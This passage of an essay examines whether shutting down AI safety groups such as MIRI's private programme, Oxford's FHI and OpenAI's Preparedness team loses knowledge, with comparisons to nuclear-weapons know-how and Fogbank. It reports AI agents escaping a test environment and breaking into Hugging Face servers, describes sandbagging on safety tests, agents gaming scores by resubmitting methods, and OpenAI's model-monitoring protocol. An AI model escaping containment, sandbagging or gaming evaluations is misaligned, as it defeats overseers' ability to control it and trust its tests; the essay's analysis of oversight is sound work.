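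Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, attract donors and get useful criticism. He also acknowledged that other people might waste time rediscovering what MIRI had already found. Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. One commenter, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, understood MIRI's reasons but thought it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Another suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would work through them anyway.

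Outsiders knew of at least one result they could not read. Soares mentioned in the announcement that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. The problem is to design an AI system that acts only on what it can prove, yet can trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. This is difficult because such a system generally cannot prove that its own methods of proof are reliable, so it seems able to trust only successors with weaker methods.

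Soares promised a paper soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he was no longer spending much time writing papers. A MIRI fundraising post from about the same time also called the paper forthcoming. MIRI (2020) listed about twenty public write-ups from that year, none on tiling agents, though the list would not have included a paper from 2019. It is unclear whether anyone else has found the same solution. Demski has kept working on a broader form of the question, but he could make progress on it without recovering what Soares found.

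This result should be fairly easy to re-create if it is lost, because MIRI had published the problem and a mathematician who finds a proof can check it without asking Soares. Until someone re-creates it, the result is safe as long as Soares remembers it or keeps his notes.

### A programme that failed in private

Outsiders have much less information for reconstructing the research directions that MIRI began in 2017. Soares described their themes and said that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but he withheld the technical details. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, the standard method of building AI systems, in which a computer improves a model through many small adjustments. The new method was meant to produce systems that people could understand and control more easily.

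In 2020 MIRI reported that this project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research, and others had moved on to different experiments. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, though he still had some hope for the theory.

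A later group would need to know which explanation was right. If the theory was wrong, the group should try something else, but if MIRI had carried out a good plan badly, better programmers might succeed. Soares himself was unsure, so a full account might not have settled the question, but it would have let others see what MIRI had built and which experiments had disappointing results, and judge for themselves. Without that account, they know only that capable people tried something of this kind and gave up.

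Repeating such work could be expensive. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and the research directions it began in 2017 had been its largest focus for several years. If that work took 40 percent of the budget, a group that unknowingly repeated one year of it would waste about $3 million and a year of effort.

However, few groups may ever want to try MIRI's approach, in which case few people would have read the account. If Soares was right that some of these ideas might help people build dangerous AI, the world may even be safer without them. It is hard to say more because MIRI also kept most of its other research private and warned that its public work did not represent the whole, so nobody can estimate from its publications how much was secret.

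### What staff cannot take with them

AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Suppose a researcher spends a year designing a test that detects when a model is hiding its reasoning. She tries it on her company's unreleased models, finds where it fails, and rewrites it six times. If the company dissolves her team, she can take her general skill to a new employer. But her confidentiality agreement probably covers the test questions, the scores and the reasons for the revisions, so she has to design the next test without them.

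Some of this secrecy protects the test. If the questions became public, a developer could train a model to pass them without making it any safer. But the secrecy also hides the reasons for the revisions, which other researchers could have used.

Researchers accused of breaking confidentiality rules can lose their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of a "breach of trust", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not describe them. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

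The researchers gave a different account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in after an incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

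Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the disputed information is confidential. Either way, other employees now know that a disagreement about what counts as sensitive can get them fired. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. Someone who later leaves a dissolved team may decide it is safer not to answer an old colleague's technical questions. That would weaken the view that closures mostly redistribute knowledge, which depends on people answering such questions.

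Outside evaluators can publish some of a team's knowledge before the team closes. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, and that report will remain available whatever happens to the OpenAI staff who helped with it.

### How quickly experts could copy the bomb

An organisation can also lose its secrets if the people who understand them retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers had no successors to teach, their tacit knowledge would disappear with them. A country that wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

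MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) presents some of their evidence. In June 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the first one. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though it was trying to copy the same bomb and several British scientists had worked on the original.

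The British case suggests that a few former members cannot be expected to take a group's knowledge with them. The laboratory that designed the American bomb had needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated, so a handful of people who had worked there could not have learned everything the work required.

But lack of skill was only one reason for the delays. The Soviet Union also had to make a massive effort to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. If that took most of the four years, lack of skill delayed the project much less than the comparison suggests. An alignment team doesn't have to build anything like a plutonium plant, though it may need a lot of computing power.

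MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at two American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired or left. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI once had about as many people working on AGI safety.

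MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the argument has limits. Textbook physics would survive, and people willing to take short cuts might still build a crude weapon reasonably quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped for disarmament, so they welcomed the idea that the skill could fade. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, which would also require dismantling the institutions and material supplies that weapons programmes depend on.

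### The recovery of Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi were predicting what would happen if design stopped. A few years later, the US government had to recover some weapons knowledge that it had allowed to lapse. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, needed more of it for a programme begun in 2000 to extend the life of an ageing model.

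*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with expertise had since retired or left. It had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

The agency recognised the danger and planned to open a new factory in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Staff would practise at the pilot plant in the meantime. But the factory opened about a year late, and work at the pilot plant stopped for a time because the agency moved the money to other projects. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort did not fix them in time, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead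 in September 2008, a year late.

The problems added $69 million to the cost. The agency spent $22 million of this on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby.

Staff had reconstructed the process from old records, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, a defence news article that draws on an official 2009 account. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the missing impurity turned out to be essential, so the agency had to change the process to put it back. Success had depended on something that looked unimportant, as it had with one of the lasers that Collins studied.

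The agency denied it had forgotten anything. In a statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting production of a complex material in a new factory. It conceded that losing experienced staff had complicated the task, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

GAO also put much of the blame on management, and noted that the factory's late opening matched the delay to the programme almost exactly. The factory opened in about March 2006, and the agency was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as the agency had expected, but the late opening had left only one year for it.

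The campaign group NukeWatch argues in *Curating the Stockpile* that the agency only needed to give Fogbank some priority, and that people had used the loss to argue for designing new warheads. Some of those who described the knowledge as lost therefore stood to gain from saying so. People who want money to reopen a research programme have the same incentive.

By the strict definition, the agency had lost nothing irreplaceable, although it recovered the knowledge too late for its original deadline. It had advantages that a new alignment group would lack: some records, a pilot plant, a way to test whether the material met its requirements, and the US Navy as a customer that badly wanted the result.

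The agency had been overconfident at the start. In 2000 it considered a cheaper substitute for Fogbank but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against that assumption. By the time the agency returned to the substitute in 2007, better computer models had made it more confident that a different material would work, so the lost knowledge mattered less.

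### AI agents as a way to find methods again

AI agents may do the same for alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one of the Superalignment team's old problems, weak-to-strong generalization. At least two of the five researchers, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, were former OpenAI colleagues working together again at Anthropic.

Suppose the weaker model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the stronger one would answer 80 percent correctly if trained on the right answers. If the stronger model trains only on the weaker model's answers and scores 79.4 percent, it has recovered 97 percent of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents recovered 97 percent of the gap on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If a closed group had known an equally good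 method and never published it, that would be a low price for finding one again.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten problems in August, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, some agents first surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again.

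A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each problem had three to five tests, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the measure of success). On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

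For comparison, 28 safety researchers, averaging two and a half years in the field, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

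Still, running five agents for 48 hours cost only about $960, or a little over $6 for each of 150 methods, plus computing time. At that rate, repeating the imagined team's eight failures would cost about $50, while a human researcher would need forty weeks. But experiments that take a person five weeks are rarely so easy to automate. Chen and colleagues also expect some harder problems to appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so testing a method on those problems would take many long runs.

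In another experiment, they gave an agent an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only part of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data, the agent closed 65 percent of the gap on a behavioural test. The released model, which had the company's full training, closed 72 percent. An agent can therefore reproduce much of the measured effect of private work without knowing how the company did it. But the agent was trying to raise its score on that test, which covered only the ten problems, while the company's training had other aims too.

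The agents depended heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed one approach from an earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of past research, the best sycophancy score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. They ran each version only once, so the size of the fall is uncertain. If the fall is real, agents are best at re-creating knowledge that is close to published work. They would have less to start from in rebuilding MIRI's private research, because outsiders know its themes but not its methods.

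Agents can also leave better records than people. In this study, each of the 1,601 methods had a written description, including those that failed. If a group that works this way closes and its files become public, its successors can look up what did not work. They would have to check for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 2.4 percent of cases. Most often, an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score.

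### Choosing a problem

In all these experiments, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success. A team that has shut down may also have known which problems were worth working on, and there is less evidence that AI can replace that judgement.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested it in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking AI models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. To find out which proposals were better, they recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each of 135 proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other.

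Other experienced researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, or in about 55 of the 92 comparisons, compared with an average of 46 by chance. No other model did clearly better than chance. When Baig and colleagues limited its reasoning, Claude Fable 5 agreed only 48 percent of the time.

The figure for people is partly due to the choice of clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues compared these judgements with those of people who had not taken part in that discussion, so the researchers had not simply persuaded each other. Talking to a colleague seems to have helped them notice things they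 had missed, and a closure takes away some of those conversations.

Both the researchers and the models may be capable of better judgement than they showed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models could not search the web. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, but they could measure this on only 18 pairs.

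An agent may do well at finding methods and badly at choosing problems because it gets much better feedback on methods. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent that proposed a poor method usually found out within hours and could try another. Someone who chooses a poor problem may not find out for years. If a new group had five possible problems and needed two years on each to tell whether it was promising, trying them all would take ten years. The group therefore has to rely on judgement, which it cannot improve quickly by practising.

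People can sometimes pass on judgement faster than that. A member of a closed team who spent two years on one of the five problems can explain in an afternoon why she gave up on it. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. But those ideas were about how to solve a problem someone else had chosen, so the result does not show that her advice about which problem to choose would be useless.

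The quality of her advice is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues measured whether researchers preferred the same proposals, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Experienced researchers often disagreed at first, so two members of the same closed team might give a newcomer opposite advice.

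## What an institution holds beyond its people and papers

While a team exists, two members who would give opposite advice can argue over lunch until they agree, and the team acts on what they decide. After a closure, each still has an opinion, but they no longer have to agree on one. Some people think a group has features of this kind that no member takes with them, such as a way of choosing questions, a place where disciplines meet, or a duty to consider all the risks together.

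A group-level ability can outlast the group's members, unlike the team-specific capital that economists measured among inventors, which ends when those particular people part. Suppose the doctors, nurses and pharmacist on a hospital ward go through every patient together at eight each morning. The hospital could replace all of them over ten years, and their successors would still catch dangerous combinations of drugs at the meeting. If the hospital abolished the meeting, the staff would know as much as before but might miss those combinations.

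FHI lost its staff, its building and its name. OpenAI's Preparedness team kept nearly all its people and files, whichever account of what happened to it is right, so anything it lost was probably something an institution holds beyond its people and papers.

### How FHI chose its questions

FHI looked for subjects that other academics neglected, tried to show that progress was possible, and handed them on once they had become respectable. Sandberg says it came to work on AI through a book about threats to human survival, which Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI grew much longer than planned. An FHI study group discussed the drafts, and its members wrote separate papers on problems they raised. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller.

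Over the same period FHI wound down its main earlier subject, the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Academics and the public were still very interested in it, but FHI's staff had decided AI and global catastrophes mattered more. Few university departments can change direction like this. Bostrom told Ough that when a lecturer in ancient philosophy retired, the philosophy faculty would hire another one.

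Former members give fairly consistent reasons for FHI's flexibility. Researchers did not have to teach, and almost all meetings were about ideas instead of plans. New staff got contracts of two or three years, which let FHI take a chance on unusual applicants. By Sandberg's rough estimate, FHI offered an extension to about 30 percent of new staff.

FHI needed to do more than hire people from several disciplines to get those disciplines to mix. Its staff often found that applicants were too attached to a narrow topic and had little interest in linking it to anyone else's. In 2018 they started a Research Scholars Programme, which brought in promising young researchers for two years to learn to work across disciplines. If enough people elsewhere had already worked this way, FHI could have recruited them instead of training them.

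These memories come from people who loved the place, and AI is the subject that made its reputation, so a fair test of how well FHI chose questions would count everything it studied, including extraterrestrial intelligence and copying a human brain into software. FHI also couldn't always choose freely. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Sandberg also acknowledges that FHI was often not the only early group in a field, and that many of its outside associates did most of the work of building these fields.

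If about 70 percent of new FHI staff left after their first short contract, most of the staff changed every few years while the way of working continued, as one would expect if the ability belonged to the group. Bostrom and Sandberg may also have maintained it by teaching the same habits to each new intake. Bostrom ran FHI from beginning to end, and Sandberg joined within months of its founding and stayed until it closed. One former colleague told Ough that Bostrom seemed much like the other researchers until one watched them in discussion.

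A member quoted in Sandberg's report thought FHI depended on rare people and an intellectual culture, and that a manager who copied its organisation chart would get an empty imitation. The member also thought the culture had already spread to other communities. On that view, FHI had something beyond its individual members, but closing the institute did not destroy all of it.

### What the administrators contributed

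Bostrom wanted to keep distractions away from his researchers, and most of that work fell to the administrators. Once, after both the funder and the university had approved a small grant, they still had to read and write 308 emails to get it into FHI's account. One of them jokingly named a unit of effort after this, "the Oxford".

Sandberg recalls that most of FHI's best administrators joined the research discussions and helped write papers, and he advises anyone founding a similar institute to hire curious people as administrators. An administrator who follows the research knows which of two delayed contracts is holding up something important. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts at FHI, sometimes worked 22-hour days. After she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

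Even good administrators could not always work around the university's rules. In 2020 the researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A philanthropic funder offered money to extend it worldwide, but the grant would have been too hard for the university to accept, partly because Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

Much of what the administrators knew lost its value when the institute closed. For example, knowing which Oxford official to email doesn't help a nonprofit that has left Oxford. Other parts of their knowledge were useful elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which started in 2012, and became its first executive director.

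Ó hÉigeartaigh also criticised his old employer, writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough heard of staff who travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty to pay for a forgotten SIM card. Sandberg lists the neglect of university politics among FHI's failures. The same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group with similar interests, which was still open when Ough wrote his history. FHI never learned to get on with its host, and it might have survived if it had been a little better at doing so.

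### Years of attrition before April 2024

A group can keep its habits while its members change, but only if new people keep arriving to learn them. The faculty froze hiring in late 2020, with occasional exceptions that FHI had to negotiate. The freeze was especially damaging because FHI relied on short contracts. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. If all of them had been on three-year contracts and FHI had extended its usual 30 percent, only 12 would have remained three years later, even if nobody had resigned.

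By June 2022 FHI had shrunk back to its 2017 staff size, and by that autumn its seminars were tailing off. It was not short of money, since Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had awarded it £13.3 million in 2018. Much of that grant was never spent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them.

The freeze was one of several causes. The pandemic emptied the office, and the building FHI moved into afterwards lacked the great whiteboards. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021. Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating poorly. The university suspended Bostrom for part of 2023, during which he could not contact his colleagues.

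Measuring the loss from the date of closure therefore misses what was lost earlier. If an institute starts ten new lines of research a year in 2019 but only two a year by 2023, comparing the years just before and after its closure shows a loss of two a year and leaves out the eight already lost. But the fall in FHI's staff overstates the loss to the field, because the AI governance researchers left as a team and could keep working together.

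Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI had about 40 people, a large grant and a working culture. Much of the group might then have moved somewhere together. Senior staff considered leaving the university, joining one of its colleges or transferring to the physics faculty, but they valued the connection with Oxford. By the time the university closed the institute, most of the group they had hoped to save had already left. A slow decline may destroy more of a group's shared abilities than a sudden closure, although it gives individuals longer to find new jobs.

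### What has a successor and what has none

Most of FHI's subjects have found other homes. The table lists the main ones that Sandberg and Ough describe.

| What FHI did | Where it continued | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Centre for the Governance of AI, independent since 2021; Toby Ord at the Oxford Martin School | The centre specialises in one subject |
| Technical AI safety | Jan Leike at Anthropic; a start-up co-founded by Stuart Armstrong | Companies employ the researchers |
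| Existential risk | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, and several newer organisations | Each has its own approach |
| The distant future | Sandberg at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research | One of FHI's senior staff, without the others |
| Informal debate across subjects | LessWrong, which grew out of a blog FHI helped to start in 2006 | Online, and open to anyone |
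| Training young generalists for two years | **No successor named** | |
| Picking neglected questions and starting work on them | **No successor named** | |

Sandberg and Ough describe where people had gone by about 2024, and small institutes can change a lot in two years. In 2026, Anthropic was still doing alignment research and LessWrong was still hosting discussions of new work. The Cambridge centre opened twelve years before FHI closed, so it took up the subject while FHI was thriving.

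The pattern in the table follows from how FHI worked. It started subjects and passed them on, so its successors mostly inherited subjects that had already matured. These successors are evidence that FHI's earlier choices survived, but little evidence of whether anyone still makes such choices. FHI supported early work on existential risk and AI safety when academics sneered at much of what it studied. If a similarly dismissed subject found no institution to support it today, hardly anyone would notice, because there would be no papers, staff or complaints.

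Other institutions may well do this job without resembling FHI. A charitable funder can pay for work on a neglected subject, and a forum can host the first arguments about it. But they don't offer several years in one building with a philosopher, an engineer and a mathematician who are all paid to take an interest in the subject. At the pub gathering that FHI's staff called its wake, Ord suggested that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right. Sandberg was sadder about it, but he also saw a benefit, because organisations can lose their purpose and go on consuming money that newer ones could use. He was glad that this had not happened to FHI.

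Some critics think little of value was lost when FHI closed. An academic from another department had the impression that Oxford's philosophers had little regard for it. Émile P. Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, and others make the more serious charge that eugenics motivated longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the distant future is a key moral priority. FHI did much to develop that view. As evidence, they cite a 1996 email in which Bostrom made offensive claims about race and intelligence, and the apology he published with it in January 2023 after learning that the email was about to become public. After an investigation, the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere.

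People who agree with Torres will be pleased that FHI no longer chooses questions for others to study, but the objection is also relevant to the institute's admirers. A small group that chooses members for their shared interests rather than their academic standing can find good questions that others miss, but it can also go wrong for years without anyone inside it noticing.

It remains unclear whether FHI's way of choosing questions is lost or only unused. Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord have taken up separate work rather than trying to build another institute with plenty of money and no faculty above them. If they had tried and succeeded, that would probably have meant the ability belonged to them rather than to the institute.

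### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to work on every kind of catastrophe. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a forum post by an OpenAI employee, described it as the main team for testing models, forecasting and assessing catastrophic risk. The team would also maintain the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which became the Preparedness Framework.

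The team's leadership was less stable than FHI's. The post named Aleksander Madry as its head. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he held the job for about five months.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president and its head of safety left. The Financial Times dated the disputed disbanding of the Preparedness team to the end of that month and reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, divided by subject. According to Engadget, OpenAI called this "streamlining" ahead of its planned public share sale.

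OpenAI described much the same arrangement in its denial. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

It is unclear how much changed in July. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams. If that was accurate, the group that the Financial Times said had been disbanded may not have been very united beforehand.

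The company soon had to make the kind of decision the team was created for. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in a forthcoming model named Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

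About a week after the reported break-up, somebody at OpenAI could still recognise a dangerous cyber capability and get work stopped. TNW noted that the company had not said who made the decision. The decision is good evidence that specialist knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that the overall view did, because cyber risk is a single subject. So soon after the break-up, the specialists would also still have remembered whatever they had learned from one another.

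### One team for every risk, or specialists beside engineers

TNW worried that no single team now sees all the risks together. That might matter for a risk like "sandbagging", a category in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Sandbagging means that a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. A model that hides its abilities this way can make every other test unreliable.

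Suppose the cyber specialists discover that a new model does badly on tests whenever it can tell it is being tested. In the same week, the biology specialists give the model a low score and conclude it is safe. If both groups were on one team, someone would probably mention the first result at a meeting, and the biologists would repeat their tests. If they work in separate departments, each group may write an accurate report and the company may still reach the wrong conclusion.

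TNW also gave the opposite argument. A central risk team can turn into a place where the company files warnings and forgets them, and its members may know the models less well than the engineers who build them. Specialists who sit with the engineers can hear about a problem earlier and may get it fixed the same day.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to this argument. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous. By all accounts it still had a Preparedness team at the time, but having a team responsible for risk as a whole did not prevent this serious gap. Nobody outside the company knows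 whether the team had asked for wider monitoring, though, so the gap may reflect the team's limited influence more than limited knowledge.

OpenAI has since written some of this coordination into a procedure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and passes them to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at once. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

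A rule like this serves some of the same purpose as the morning meeting on the hospital ward. It brings the right people together, whoever they are that year, and it would survive another reorganisation. But it works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of and set the system to detect. The biologists in the example would not have learned from a routine alert that their test was worthless, because discovering that requires a person to notice that two results from different subjects are connected.

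### A committee whose members serve for a year

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to notice such things. When OpenAI created the group, it described it as bringing together expertise from across the company. The group reviews reports on each important new model, judges how capable the model is in each risk category, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

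If the group works well, that partly answers TNW's worry, because the overall view never depended on the Preparedness team alone. But the group mostly reads what others write, so it can connect the cyber specialists' discovery with the biologists' low score only if both appear in the reports and a member notices the link.

Members serve for one year. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders may reappoint people to keep "continuity of knowledge and experience", while still bringing in fresh views. The chair is also expected to rotate. These one-year terms resemble FHI's short contracts and carry the same risk. If the group has nine members and OpenAI reappoints six of them each year, regardless of how long they have served, about four of the original nine will remain after two years to remember why the group once rejected a safeguard. The framework sets no minimum number of reappointments, so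 all nine members could be new after a single year.

Written records can make up for some of this, but they can be incomplete. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and the reasons for them, and its framework lists what changed between versions. OpenAI used to check whether a safeguard worked by repeating the original capability tests on the protected model. In one entry on the list, it calls that approach flawed and announces a more thorough one, but does not explain the flaw. A new member would learn not to repeat the old method, but might adopt another with the same weakness.

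The group will need that memory soon, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. People who remember why the company chose each threshold can tell which were carefully argued and which were guesses. If those people have moved to other work in the same building, the staff revising the framework can ask them, if they know whom to ask.

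Outsiders might also come to hold some of the overall view. In November 2026 OpenAI began bringing in assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An assessor who returned every year could remember more of the company's past decisions than a committee whose members change annually. For now these arrangements are a pilot, and the assessors are still learning how the company works.

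## How duplicated work and stalled research could settle the question

If closures destroy knowledge, later researchers should often repeat a closed group's results or mistakes without knowing it, and some of the group's lines of research should stop even though people still want the answers. If closures mostly redistribute it, there should be little extra repetition, and the research should continue under other employers. For example, an outside assessor who returned to OpenAI every year might notice a new team repeating a test that an earlier team had tried and dropped, which would be fairly direct evidence that somebody had lost knowledge because of a closure.

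Neither duplicated work nor stalled research is enough by itself to prove that a closure destroyed knowledge. Scientists often repeat one another's work and abandon subjects, so an investigator needs to know how often each happens when no group has closed.

### How often people discover the same thing twice

Scientists have independently made similar discoveries in thousands of cases, according to the sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Some of these discoveries were almost simultaneous. In other cases, a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years earlier. Two sociologists had published a list of about 150 examples in 1922. Merton thought such discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are looking, and he noted that other writers had been rediscovering this idea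 for centuries.

In an earlier paper, Merton had proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, meaning that more than one scientist would make them independently, so a discovery made only once needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of his results were still unknown when he died, and other scientists later rediscovered them. If Merton was right, other researchers would eventually rediscover most of what a closed group knew.

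Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that somebody else had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. A later study of protein structures found a similar 2.9 percent. Disputes between patent applicants suggest a much lower rate, around 0.02 percent of applications.

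Clancy then used these rates to estimate what happens to an idea that somebody drops. If other people have a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. The estimate assumes that the yearly chance is the same every year and for every idea. Clancy thinks independent discovery is much more common for ideas that people already know to be important.

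These figures make duplicated work harder to interpret. Suppose a group closes and leaves 50 unpublished ideas. At Clancy's rates, other people would publish three or four of them within three years, and might well have done so even if the group had stayed open. Finding three duplicates therefore gives an investigator no reason to blame the closure. The other 47 ideas may also have been lost, because a count of duplicated work can reveal a loss only on questions that somebody else takes up.

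Knowledge can also exist for decades without reaching the people who need it. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who spent 20 years asking everyone in the United States who might know how to solve a particular problem. Near the end of the Cold War, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. A researcher who needs the unpublished files of a dissolved company team is in a similar position.

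### Overlooking people who are still at work

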